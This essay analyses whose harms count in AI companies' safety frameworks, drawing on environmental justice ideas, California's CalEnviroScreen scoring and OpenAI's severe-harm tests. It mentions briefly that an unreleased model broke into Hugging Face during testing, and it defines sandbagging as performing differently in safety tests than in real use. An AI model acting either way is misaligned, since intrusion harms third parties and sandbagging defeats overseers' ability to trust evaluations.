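# Whose harms count in AI companies' safety frameworks: a distributional analysis

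## Safety frameworks and environmental justice

A safety framework is an AI company's policy on which severe risks it tests its frontier models for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Most of these risks, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks, could kill many people or do enormous economic damage. Environmental justice is a movement and field of study concerned with who bears pollution and who decides about it. It began in the United States in the early 1980s, about four decades before the first safety framework.

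The people who write AI companies' safety frameworks have had little contact with those who campaign against pollution. In both fields, someone has to decide which harms are big enough and certain enough to act on, and the people deciding often aren't those who would get hurt. Distributional analysis is the study of how harm or benefit is divided among groups. Applied to safety frameworks, it means working out whose injuries would lead a company to test, restrict or halt a model.

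### Where the frameworks came from

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) dates the idea of safety frameworks to 2023. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, was the first to propose them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first to adopt one, and dates version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026).

Several companies followed on their own, and then two governments made the practice general. On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government highlighted the Chinese and Emirati firms on the list. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025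 METR counted twelve published frameworks, while its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

The wording of the voluntary commitments affects who has a say. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, signatories undertake to set thresholds at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable" unless they reduce it. They should set these thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. Companies may also consult countries that host no AI company but whose citizens use their models, but the commitments don't require this. Under the last commitment, a company explains how, "if at all", outsiders, including the public, take part in assessing its risks and the adequacy of its framework. Read literally,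 a company could meet that commitment by explaining that they take no part.

The law has since begun to require safety frameworks. As Stelling, Murray and colleagues describe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), companies that sign the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework. It remains unclear what would count as a violation.

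### How a framework works

The process starts with a threat model, a plausible path from something an AI model can do to a disaster. In a typical one, a person with an undergraduate science degree who could not make a biological weapon alone gets enough help from the model to make one. The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the path becomes realistic and new safeguards are required. It then runs evaluations, which test whether the model has reached that level. These have to draw out the model's full ability, because a weak test would make a dangerous model look harmless. Companies typically run evaluations during training, before release and afterwards.

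If the model is at or near the threshold, the company applies safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft. Others limit what users can get out of the model once it is on sale. The company then decides whether to release the model, wait, or stop development. Stelling and colleagues call the underlying logic "if-then". If a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of control must reach a matching level, and companies should commit to pausing if they can't achieve this.

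Some AI companies' safety frameworks lack elements that others include. In METR's December 2025 count, all twelve frameworks included deployment safeguards and eleven included security for model weights, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The most common threat models were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

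On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unfinished Astra model, and that it was pausing work and slowing the model down, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). By 18 August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold in its framework, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level, which called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI released it two days later, as Franzen reported in *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026).

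So a safety framework can slow a company down, at least for a few weeks. But the finding covers only what the model can do to well-protected systems, not who would suffer from an attack or how well protected their own systems are.

The decision step is also the one companies have been most willing to loosen. Anthropic once committed to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy, but did not lower any existing safeguard, as the research centre GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic argued, and repeats in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful developers set the pace. This is a serious argument about total risk, but it does not address how that risk is distributed.

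Outside assessors have rated the frameworks poorly for other reasons. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. The scores measure written commitments, so a company's conduct may be better or worse than its score. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades the companies' safety practices more broadly. Its graders wrote that the frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

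The most telling result in Stelling and colleagues for a distributional analysis is that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and worked instead from categories fixed in advance. A harm outside those categories has no threat model, so it gets no threshold, evaluation or safeguard under the framework, however many people it affects. Companies may still address it elsewhere, as Anthropic does by leaving harms other than catastrophic risk to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. The frameworks of Cohere and NVIDIA do mention discrimination. In most companies, though, such a harm doesn't trigger the process that leads to a decision to release or halt.

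### Environmental justice and its tools

The environmental justice movement began in Warren County, North Carolina, in 1982, when residents and activists in a predominantly Black and poor community protested against a landfill for soil contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. As Paul (2025) recounts in *Principles for Environmental Justice in Technology*, national civil rights organisations joined the protests, and in 1983 the US General Accounting Office documented a correlation between the location of hazardous waste facilities and the race of nearby residents. The sociologist Robert Bullard published work on Houston the same year. In 1987 the United Church of Christ, a Protestant denomination, published *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States*. Together with Bullard's work, it gave the movement systematic evidence that communities of colour were far more likely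 to bear environmental hazards than white or richer ones (Paul, 2025).

Mainstream environmental policy at the time dealt largely with conservation and regulatory compliance. The new studies compared neighbourhoods rather than individual sites. A regulator who checks whether each landfill meets its standard can pass them all without noticing that they cluster in the same kind of neighbourhood. In 1991 a summit of activists adopted the Principles of Environmental Justice, which included protection from harm for everyone and a right to self-determination. In 1994 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to address the disparate effects of pollution on minority and low-income populations.

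Scholars distinguish the demand for self-determination from the demand for a fair share of the pollution. Distributive justice concerns who bears the burden, while procedural justice concerns who takes part in deciding. Either can exist without the other. An agency might spread landfills evenly across a state without consulting anybody, or hold a dozen public meetings and still put the landfill in Warren County. Scholars usually add recognition, which means treating affected people's varied circumstances and experience as relevant. Paul describes a gradual shift in the field from the distribution of burdens towards participation and the standing of local knowledge, because activists kept finding that agencies consulted them only as a formality.

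Three tools from environmental justice are useful for examining safety frameworks. All three rely on the distinction between hazard (the source of danger), exposure (people's contact with it) and vulnerability (the weaknesses that turn contact into harm).

Cumulative impact assessment measures the combined burden of all hazards on a population, given its existing vulnerabilities, instead of assessing one source at a time. For example, a district might have a refinery, a motorway and a waste depot, each within its legal limit, and many children who already have asthma. Regulators who issued three separate permits would miss the combined burden on the district. California has built a scoring system to measure this burden.

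Disparate exposure is a difference between groups in how much of a hazard reaches them. Measuring it requires data broken down by group, because the population average can be low even when a small group receives nearly all the exposure.

Community-based risk definition lets the people exposed to a hazard help decide what counts as a risk and how to measure it. It comes before the other two, because residents may be worried about something that nobody is recording.

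### Earlier attempts to carry these ideas to AI

Rakova and Dobbe (2023), in *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, made the most direct attempt to apply environmental justice to the assessment of AI harms. They argue that in algorithmic audits, which examine automated systems for harmful effects, auditors define the system too narrowly, as data and code. In their view, it also includes the mines, data centres and waste dumps it depends on and the social relations it enters.

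Rakova and Dobbe recommend broadening the inputs of an assessment and opening up its outputs, so that it includes neglected issues, marginal perspectives and uncertainties that experts had set aside, rather than ending in a single recommendation. Their example is deliberative mapping, in which specialists and citizens appraise options through numerical decision analysis and discussion. Researchers have used it to study the disposal of British radioactive waste. Rakova and Dobbe also recommend meaningful access to redress, so that people can report a harm, contest a decision and obtain a remedy, whether or not they were the system's intended users. Finally, they recommend assessing impact in the place where the system operates and letting local communities develop their own audit methods. They pass on a warning about "participation washing", in which consultation lends legitimacy to an exploitative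 project.

The Seoul commitments have some gaps when compared with these recommendations. They make outside participation optional, and they encourage third parties to report vulnerabilities but don't provide redress for people harmed by a model. They accommodate differences between places more than one might expect, since they allow companies to define thresholds by "deployment contexts" as well as by capabilities.

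However, the paper gives auditors a list of questions without a worked audit to show what the answers would change. Auditors also examine systems in use, where there are people to talk to, while much of the work under a safety framework happens before a model has any users.

Paul goes further and proposes principles for all technology, including that its burdens and benefits be equally shared and that communities be free to refuse it. Another is that everything about a technology's creation be freely available, so that anyone can repair or modify it. This conflicts with eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's count, which commit companies to securing model weights on the ground that a thief could use them for mass harm. Both wider access and tighter security can be defended as protecting people without power, and the environmental justice literature doesn't settle which should take priority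 when the hazard is a weapon.

*Measuring Justice*, from the research institute Data & Society, gives a cautionary example from the history of environmental impact statements, the official studies that US law has required for major projects since around 1970. Before the Trans-Alaska Pipeline was built, researchers prepared a statement weighing its effects on wildlife, ecosystems and human cultures against its expected benefits. Inuit leaders feared that the huge construction project and the influx of workers would threaten whole ways of life. The statement covered the ecological effects but did not fully examine the social ones. The Department of the Interior pressed the nation's need for oil, and officials used the statement to justify building the pipeline.

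Something similar could happen with safety frameworks. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which set out its reasoning on whether the benefits of its models to the world justify their risks. The company that wants to release the model writes the report. Anthropic also provides for outside review, which should help guard against self-deception. Review would do less about the problem the Inuit leaders raised, which is that a benefit to the world can outweigh a risk to the world even though the two fall on different people.

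Rakova and Dobbe noted a lack of studies on what environmental justice means for assessing AI. There still appears to be no published study that applies all three tools to safety frameworks, so anyone applying them has to rely on argument and example rather than an established method.

### Limits of the pollution analogy

The comparison with environmental justice holds best for how decisions are made. An AI company, like the operator of a chemical plant, creates a hazard, profits from the activity behind it and knows more about it than outsiders do. Both face rules that address dangers one at a time. AI also causes pollution in the literal sense. Data centres need electricity and water, and people who live near their generators breathe the exhaust, as a power plant's neighbours do.

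The analogy with environmental justice is weaker when it comes to locating and measuring harm. Pollution occurs in a particular place, and its dose can often be measured. An inspector can take an air sample at a refinery's fence and compare the reading with the known effects of benzene. A person harmed by a chatbot may live anywhere, and there is no accepted unit for measuring their exposure. Data & Society says of impact assessments that effects observable in a single community become hard to trace at regional or global scale, and that social effects often don't even appear concrete. Cumulative assessment requires adding up burdens, which involves a good deal of judgement when there is no common unit.

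Place also helps define who the community is. The community around a landfill is roughly the people who live nearby. The users of an AI model, or the people in the images it generates, may never have met, and it is far from obvious who could speak for them. Data & Society cautions that even in ordinary cases the word "community" can hide disagreements and differences of power.

Catastrophic risk poses a harder problem because the environmental justice movement built its case on damage that had already happened and that researchers could map, while safety frameworks are largely about capabilities that do not exist yet. Stelling and colleagues point out that some of the resulting harms could be irreversible or global, which leaves little room to learn from accidents. Exposure data on an engineered pandemic, for example, would be available only after the pandemic had begun. This is a good reason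 to set thresholds by what a model can do rather than by a count of victims. However, it does not justify leaving out the harms that AI systems already cause to identifiable people, since those victims could be counted.

Harms from AI are harder to measure than air pollution, mainly because the people affected have less access to the data. Residents near a refinery can buy an air monitor and check the operator's figures. For a chatbot, the closest thing to a measure of exposure is usually the record of conversations, which the company holds.

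## How California scores cumulative pollution

California uses CalEnviroScreen to compare the combined burden of pollution across its neighbourhoods. The state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) released the first version in 2013 and version 5.0 on 1 July 2026. The system ranks about 9,100 census tracts, which usually hold around 4,000 people each.

The ranking affects where a lot of money goes. California's cap-and-invest programme charges companies for their greenhouse gas emissions, and at least a quarter of the proceeds must go to "disadvantaged communities". The California Environmental Protection Agency (CalEPA), which includes OEHHA, chooses most of these communities by their CalEnviroScreen scores, as it explains in *Disadvantaged Communities (DAC) Designation 2026* (2026).

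### From 23 indicators to one score

CalEPA's 2005 working definition of cumulative impacts covers the combined emissions and discharges in an area from all sources, including accidents. It also includes sensitive populations and socioeconomic factors where data exist. CalEnviroScreen is a screening tool that applies one method to the whole state. A full cumulative impact assessment would instead tailor its method to the decision being made, as August, Bangia and colleagues explain in *CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Technical Report* (2026).

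OEHHA uses 23 indicators in four components. Its worked example is a tract in Parlier, southeast of Fresno.

| Component | Indicators | Parlier's average percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures | Ozone, fine particles, children's lead risk from housing, diesel particles, drinking water contaminants, pesticide use, toxic releases, traffic | 64.57 |
| Environmental effects | Cleanup sites, groundwater threats, hazardous waste, impaired waters, small air toxic sites, solid waste | 40.96 |
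| Sensitive populations | Asthma, cardiovascular disease, diabetes, low birth weight | 88.54 |
| Socioeconomic factors | Education, housing burden, linguistic isolation, poverty, unemployment | 81.27 |

OEHHA first ranks the tracts on each indicator and converts each rank to a percentile, the percentage of ranked tracts with a lower value. A tract without the hazard gets a zero and is not ranked. The Parlier tract's pesticide use, about 3,050 pounds per square mile, puts it at a percentile of 95.15. Its drinking water contamination is among the worst in the state (99.85), but its traffic is light (14.65).

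Percentiles put pounds of pesticide and parts per million of ozone on the same scale, but they discard the size of the differences between tracts. If farmers around Parlier used ten times as much pesticide, the tract's pesticide percentile would rise by less than five points. August and colleagues argue that the order of the tracts is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between them. They also want a high score to reflect many high readings rather than a few extreme ones. That suits a cumulative score, but a community with one overwhelming hazard can rank below one with several lesser hazards.

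OEHHA then averages the percentiles within each component and combines the four averages. For Parlier the calculation is:

- Pollution burden = (exposures + ½ × environmental effects) ÷ 1.5 = (64.57 + 20.48) ÷ 1.5 = 56.70
- Population characteristics = (sensitive populations + socioeconomic factors) ÷ 2 = (88.54 + 81.27) ÷ 2 = 84.91
- Scaled pollution burden = 56.70 ÷ 82.39 × 10 = 6.88
- Scaled population characteristics = 84.91 ÷ 96.71 × 10 = 8.78
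- CalEnviroScreen score = 6.88 × 8.78 = 60.41

The divisors 82.39 and 96.71 are the highest values any California tract reached, so each half of the score runs from 0 to 10 and the product can't exceed 100. A score of 60.41 puts the Parlier tract in the top 5% of the state.

Environmental effects count half as much as exposures because a nearby cleanup site shows that pollutants are present but doesn't show that people come into contact with them. This weighting is a judgement, and it affects the results. With equal weights, Parlier's pollution burden before scaling would fall from 56.7 to 52.8, while the burden of a tract with clean air but several waste sites would rise.

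### Multiplying instead of adding

Suppose one tract scores 9 for pollution and 1 for vulnerability, while another scores 5 for each. Adding the two halves would give both tracts 10, but OEHHA multiplies them, so the first gets 9 and the second gets 25. Places where pollution and vulnerability coincide therefore score higher than they would under addition, relative to other places. Multiplication also makes the effect of extra pollution depend on how vulnerable the residents are. One more point of pollution burden adds 8.78 points to the score in Parlier, but only 2 points in a tract whose population score is 2.

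The main argument for multiplying is medical. August and colleagues cite research on postmenopausal women in which the association between long-term exposure to particles and cardiovascular disease was 50% stronger in poorer neighbourhoods. They add that some people, such as children, may be ten times as sensitive as others to some chemicals. Emergency planners also multiply, calculating risk as threat times vulnerability.

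However, this evidence concerns doses, while OEHHA multiplies averages of ranks. If poverty makes a given dose more harmful, the score should reflect that interaction, but not necessarily by multiplying averaged ranks. *Encoding Justice with Data* (Daouda and Gould, 2026) reviewed the indices that US government bodies use to identify burdened communities. Colorado, Michigan and Pennsylvania also multiply pollution by vulnerability, while New York and Maryland add the two.

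Whether scores are added or multiplied has little effect on which places rank highest. Cushing, Faust and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in Cumulative Environmental Health Impacts in California*, using CalEnviroScreen 1.1, which scored zip codes instead of census tracts. Adding instead of multiplying changed 11 of the 176 zip codes in the most affected tenth, and those that dropped out all stayed within the top 15%. Removing a single indicator displaced 7 to 27 zip codes, depending on the indicator, so the choice of what to measure could matter more than how the scores are combined.

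### Three measures of disparate exposure

A CalEnviroScreen score describes a place, so to find out whether one group of people is exposed to more pollution than another, researchers have to combine pollution data with data on who lives where. An invented city with five neighbourhoods of 1,000 people each can show how the common measures work.

| Neighbourhood | Low-income residents | Other residents | Fine particles (µg/m³) |
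|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 16 |
| 2 | 600 | 400 | 12 |
| 3 | 400 | 600 | 10 |
| 4 | 200 | 800 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 1,000 | 5 |

**Population-weighted mean exposure** is the average pollution level in the places where a group's members live:

Mean exposure = Σ(pᵢ × xᵢ) ÷ Σpᵢ

Here xᵢ is the pollution in neighbourhood i and pᵢ is the number of group members living there. For low-income residents, the mean is (800 × 16 + 600 × 12 + 400 × 10 + 200 × 7 + 0 × 5) ÷ 2,000 = 12.7 µg/m³. The same calculation gives 8.2 µg/m³ for the other residents and 10 µg/m³ for the whole city.

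**The ratio of group averages** divides one group's mean by the other's:

Ratio = 12.7 ÷ 8.2 = 1.55

Low-income residents therefore breathe air with 55% more fine particles on average, but an average can hide larger differences at the extreme. 40% of low-income residents live in neighbourhood 1, the most polluted part of the city, compared with just under 7% of other residents, which makes them six times as likely to live there.

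**The concentration index** uses the whole ranking of neighbourhoods, from the most disadvantaged to the least:

C = [2 ÷ (n × μ)] × Σ(xᵢ × Rᵢ) − 1

Here n is the number of neighbourhoods and μ is their mean pollution. Rᵢ is neighbourhood i's fractional rank, (i − 0.5) ÷ n, which runs from 0.1 for neighbourhood 1 to 0.9 for neighbourhood 5. The sum is 16 × 0.1 + 12 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.9 = 19.6, so C = 2 ÷ 50 × 19.6 − 1 = −0.216.

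The index can range from −1 to 1. It is zero when pollution is equal everywhere and negative when disadvantaged places bear more of it. Cushing and colleagues multiply its absolute value by 75 to estimate the percentage of the hazard that would have to move from the disadvantaged half of the neighbourhoods to the other half to make the distribution even. In the invented city, that is about 16%.

The ratio and the index are both relative and can be misleading on their own, so the group means need to appear alongside them. If a new power station added 10 µg/m³ to every neighbourhood, the gap between the two groups would still be 4.5 µg/m³, but the ratio would fall to 1.25 and the index would halve to −0.108. The city would be more equal by both measures, although everyone's air had got worse.

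### Race, poverty and pollution in California

Cushing and colleagues calculated the concentration index for each of the 11 pollution indicators in CalEnviroScreen 1.1 across 1,759 zip codes. They ranked the zip codes once by the share of residents who were non-Hispanic white and once by the share living above twice the federal poverty line. Every hazard except fine particles fell disproportionately on zip codes with more residents of colour. Only five of the 11 fell disproportionately on poorer zip codes: pesticide use, ozone, diesel particles, cleanup sites and solid waste. No hazard fell disproportionately on whiter or richer zip codes.

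Pesticides and toxic releases were the hazards most unequally distributed by race. The 60% of zip codes with the highest proportions of residents of colour accounted for more than 95% of the state's agricultural pesticide use. Distributing the most unequal hazards evenly would have required moving about a third of each.

The researchers also compared residents' odds of living in the most affected tenth of zip codes by overall score. Compared with non-Hispanic white residents, the odds were 6.2 times as high for Hispanic residents, 5.8 times for African Americans, 1.9 times for Native Americans, and 1.8 times for Asian and Pacific Islander residents. Odds are the chance of living in such a place divided by the chance of not living there, so these figures are larger than the ratios of the chances themselves. (In the invented city, low-income residents are six times as likely to live in neighbourhood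 1, but their odds are 9.3 times as high.) City living explained little of the difference for Hispanic residents and African Americans, whose odds were still 5.8 and 5.2 times as high after the researchers adjusted for population density.

Finding a racial gap in a score that counted race would be circular. Version 1.0 of CalEnviroScreen included racial composition, but OEHHA dropped it from later versions, according to *Retooling CalEnviroScreen*. Those versions still count linguistic isolation, which probably raises the overall scores of areas with many immigrants. The results for individual pollutants are therefore better evidence of a racial gap than the overall scores.

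There are other reasons for some caution. The study's concentration index gives every zip code the same weight, though their populations ranged from 1 to 105,549, so it describes places better than people. The authors, who all worked at OEHHA at the time, also note that the index doesn't measure health risk. None of this makes the overall pattern doubtful.

### The dispute over the rankings

An outside audit, *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool* (Huynh, Chin and colleagues, 2024), reproduced the CalEnviroScreen model from public data and found it highly sensitive to subjective modelling choices. An earlier version of the audit, *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool* (2023), estimated that 16% of tracts could gain or lose their designation depending on such choices. Cushing and colleagues had called version 1.1 "relatively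 robust", but they based this mainly on tests that removed one indicator at a time.

The audit also estimated that designation increased tracts' funding by 104%, with a range of 62% to 145%, which came to $2.08 billion over four years. Since a fixed share of tracts qualifies by overall score, any change to the model that brings one tract in pushes another out. Huynh and colleagues warned that someone could therefore manipulate the model to favour particular places.

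OEHHA uses emergency room visits for asthma to gauge how sensitive an area's residents are to air pollution. But immigrants, among others, are less likely to go to an emergency room, as Piedmont Exedra reported in its coverage of the audit, so a neighbourhood where sick people avoid hospitals may look healthier than it is.

OEHHA released a draft of CalEnviroScreen 5.0 in January 2026, and more than 100 groups in the San Francisco Bay Area wrote to the state to object, according to Local News Matters' *Bay Area groups push back on California map that determines disadvantaged communities* (2026). The draft placed six tracts in San Francisco's Chinatown and Tenderloin districts in the top quarter, but the final version removed them from that group (CalMatters, 2026). One Chinatown tract ended up at the 74.5th percentile, half a point below the cut-off.

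Brightline Defense (2026), a San Francisco environmental justice group, calculated that CalEPA's preliminary list of disadvantaged communities included 162 of the Bay Area's 1,764 tracts, or 9.2%, compared with 29.7% statewide. The Bay Area might have fewer of the worst-affected places, so the difference doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. Brightline Defense argues more convincingly that averages can hide poverty within a tract. If a tract contains both luxury flats and single-room-occupancy hotels, where poor tenants live in tiny rooms with shared bathrooms, its average income will look moderate. The scores also have no indicator for indoor air.

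*State Vulnerability Metric Overlooks San Francisco Neighborhoods* (Inside Climate News, 2026) described how this affects Shirley Jackson, 73, who has asthma and has survived two cancers. She has lived for 15 years in a room with mould, mice and no ventilation system. Since her tract first qualified as disadvantaged in 2017, richer people have moved in and its median household income has roughly doubled. The tract has now lost its designation, though Jackson said conditions in the neighbourhood hadn't improved.

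OEHHA accepted much of the criticism. In *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft*, it acknowledged that gentrification can mask the vulnerability of long-term residents, and that a lower relative score doesn't mean a burden has gone away. Complaints from Bayview-Hunters Point, a San Francisco district with a contaminated former naval shipyard, also led it to find two mistakes. The draft had left out part of the diesel emissions data, and a wrong address had placed a large hazardous waste producer outside the local tract. OEHHA corrected both and added a warning to its map for tracts whose scores had changed sharply. Statewide, 183 tracts had moved by more than 30 percentile points since version 4.0.

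But the agency would not change the model's weights or structure for version 5.0, saying that this needed longer study. It also declined to use more detailed local data because, as Álvaro Alvarado, who oversees the programme, told the San Francisco Public Press, "the more affluent communities are going to have the most data". He also rejected giving more weight to tracts with more people, because it would disadvantage rural areas even where they were more polluted. These are good reasons. A statewide ranking that used each city's best measurements would favour the cities that could afford to take them.

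They are less persuasive in defence of a sharp cut-off. If reasonable modelling choices can move a tract across the line, half a percentile point is a poor basis for deciding who gets priority. CalEPA softens the cut-off by carrying over tracts from the previous list. According to Inside Climate News, Huynh's team found that this made the designation 41% less sensitive to small changes, and that combining three versions of CalEnviroScreen would make it 71% less sensitive. CalEPA declined to go back that far, arguing that the older data were out of date and that a longer list would leave less money for the places in greatest need.

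The final list, published in September 2026, followed the same rules as the preliminary one. OEHHA's *SB 535 Disadvantaged Communities* lists 2,259 tracts that qualified by overall score, 9 by pollution burden alone, and 436 through overlap with the 2022 list. The final list also includes tribal lands.

### What a score for AI harms would need

There appears to be no comparable score for AI harms. Judging by California's, one would need groups of people in place of census tracts, a list of hazards, and data on each group's exposure and vulnerability. Parts of each exist, but nobody seems to have combined them.

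Census tracts are convenient because everyone lives in exactly one of them, whereas groups affected by AI overlap. A poor child who often uses chatbots would count three times in a ranking of groups. Official statistics divide people by age, income and language, but they have no category for people whose photographs someone has altered with an image generator. Recognition, which Rakova and Dobbe count as part of justice, would therefore affect the scores, because a group that nobody has named can't receive one. A ranking of ten groups would also be much coarser than California's ranking of 9,100 tracts, since each place would be worth about ten percentile points.

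The companies' safety frameworks list only a few hazards, mostly possible catastrophes. A cumulative score would also have to include present harms, such as fraud or discrimination. OEHHA added diabetes and small sources of toxic air pollution to version 5.0 after working with community organisations, so a list can grow when people outside the agency have a say in it.

Exposure data would be the hardest part to obtain, but California managed without direct measurements of people's exposure to pollution. August and colleagues acknowledge that no such data exist statewide, so OEHHA uses substitutes such as traffic volumes, emissions and pollutant concentrations in the air. For AI, the equivalents might be the number of users in each age group, the time they spend with a model and how often it gives a particular kind of harmful answer. AI companies hold much of this information, whereas California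 built its score from public data that Huynh and colleagues could use to check it. Usage records would also miss people who never use the model, such as the targets of AI-written scams.

Vulnerability data are the most widely available. Governments already publish the figures on health, poverty, education and language that OEHHA uses, but these figures are not linked to the people exposed to a given AI system. A designer would also need evidence that a trait such as poverty makes a particular AI harm worse, as it does with air pollution. Without it, the designer would have no good reason to multiply exposure by vulnerability instead of adding them.

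A relative score like CalEnviroScreen's could not replace a capability threshold. A quarter of California's tracts will always be in the top quarter, however clean the air becomes. August and colleagues also warn against using the tool to make forecasts or to judge the effects of a proposed action. A similar tool could not show, for example, how much the AI company xAI's gas turbines add to pollution in Memphis and Southaven. Releasing a model is also a proposed action, so the same warning would apply. A relative score could help a company decide which groups to study first, but the company would still have to decide how much harm to any of them was too much.

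## What four AI labs count as severe harm

AI companies state how much harm is too much in their safety frameworks, usually in a definition or footnote of a few lines. OpenAI sets its threshold in numbers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe theirs in words, and California and New York have written numerical thresholds into law.

### OpenAI's bar and its five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of model ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

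The text dates from April 2025, and OpenAI is rewriting it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026 because of the finding about Astra's cyber capabilities and a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model during testing. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still has the same three tracked categories.

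OpenAI tracks a risk only if it passes five tests:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of model ability that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the path leads to harm above the bar.
- **Net new:** nobody could have caused the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
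- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

OpenAI doesn't discuss whom these tests leave out, but the wording gives a fair idea.

Whether a path to harm looks plausible depends on who looks for it. OpenAI relies on its own research and, where it sees fit, on feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. This process is likely to miss people who know a harm from experience but have no expert to describe it. A plausible path is also harder to find for harms with many causes. If an employer, a bank and a landlord each use software that rejects the same woman slightly too often, her poverty cannot be traced to any one model.

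Requiring risks to be measurable favours harms that depend on the model over harms that depend on the person using it. OpenAI can test whether a model helps a novice fix a laboratory procedure, because the answer will be much the same whoever asks. Whether months of conversation leave someone more isolated depends on that person's age, health and friends. OpenAI's tests therefore measure the hazard but capture little of people's exposure or vulnerability. OpenAI does include some hard-to-measure risks in its "Research Categories", where it works on better tests, but only if they could cause severe harm. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in safety tests than in real use.

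The severity test leaves out small groups, however badly they are hurt. A disaster that killed everyone in a town of 900 people would not meet the threshold of "thousands". Fear and humiliation count only if somebody can express them as economic damage. A dollar threshold is also harder to reach where people are poor.

OpenAI's "net new" test works in the opposite direction to CalEnviroScreen, California's pollution score, in which an existing burden raises a place's priority. Under OpenAI's test, a harm that was already common in 2021 is a weaker candidate for tracking, which disadvantages people whom fraudsters or biased officials were already hurting. However, a harm can also be new in its scale or cost, so fraud would arguably pass the test if criminals who could once cheat a hundred pensioners a week could now cheat a million.

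Finally, the test for instantaneous or irremediable harm tends to exclude slow damage that someone could put right, even if the people harmed can't get the remedy. A man wrongly refused a disability benefit, for example, can appeal only if he knows the rules and is well enough to fight the case. Slow harms can still meet the test if they are irremediable, which is partly why OpenAI kept AI self-improvement on the list. Every death is irremediable, so one could read the test as covering deaths that build up over years. OpenAI could reply that it would have time to correct the product before the deaths reached the thousands.

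To see how the tests combine, suppose a chatbot's mistaken medical advice killed 400 people a year, most of whom couldn't afford a doctor. This could plausibly happen, and companies already test models on medical questions. After five years, 2,000 people would have died, enough to count as thousands. But people could already find bad medical advice online in 2021, and the deaths would come one at a time, with many chances to fix the model. OpenAI would probably not track this risk, though it would track the risk that a model might help someone kill 2,000 people with a pathogen in one attack.

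### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category until April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the earlier rules, OpenAI would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". A persuasion rating above medium could therefore have prevented a model's release.

OpenAI's main reason for the change was that the framework covered only risks that met its definition of severe harm, and persuasion did not. It also pointed out that it already prohibited people from using its products to manipulate political views and investigated influence operations. It argued that many of the problems needed solutions across society, such as ways of showing where a picture or video came from, and it supported state bills on this in Florida and California.

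OpenAI didn't say which of the five tests persuasion had failed. Severity is the least convincing explanation. Radio propaganda helped to organise the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, so it isn't hard to imagine how persuasion could lead to thousands of deaths. OpenAI would have a stronger case on measurement, because no laboratory test can show whether a model could bring about something similar. That depends on the listeners, the country's politics and who has weapons.

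That argument would have justified making persuasion a research category, as OpenAI did with nuclear and radiological risks in the same revision. Instead, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Its research on users' emotional well-being and on bias, mentioned in the same passage, is also outside the framework. According to Fortune, AI safety experts were divided over the revision as a whole. Some praised its clearer risk categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns.

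### Anthropic's definition in words

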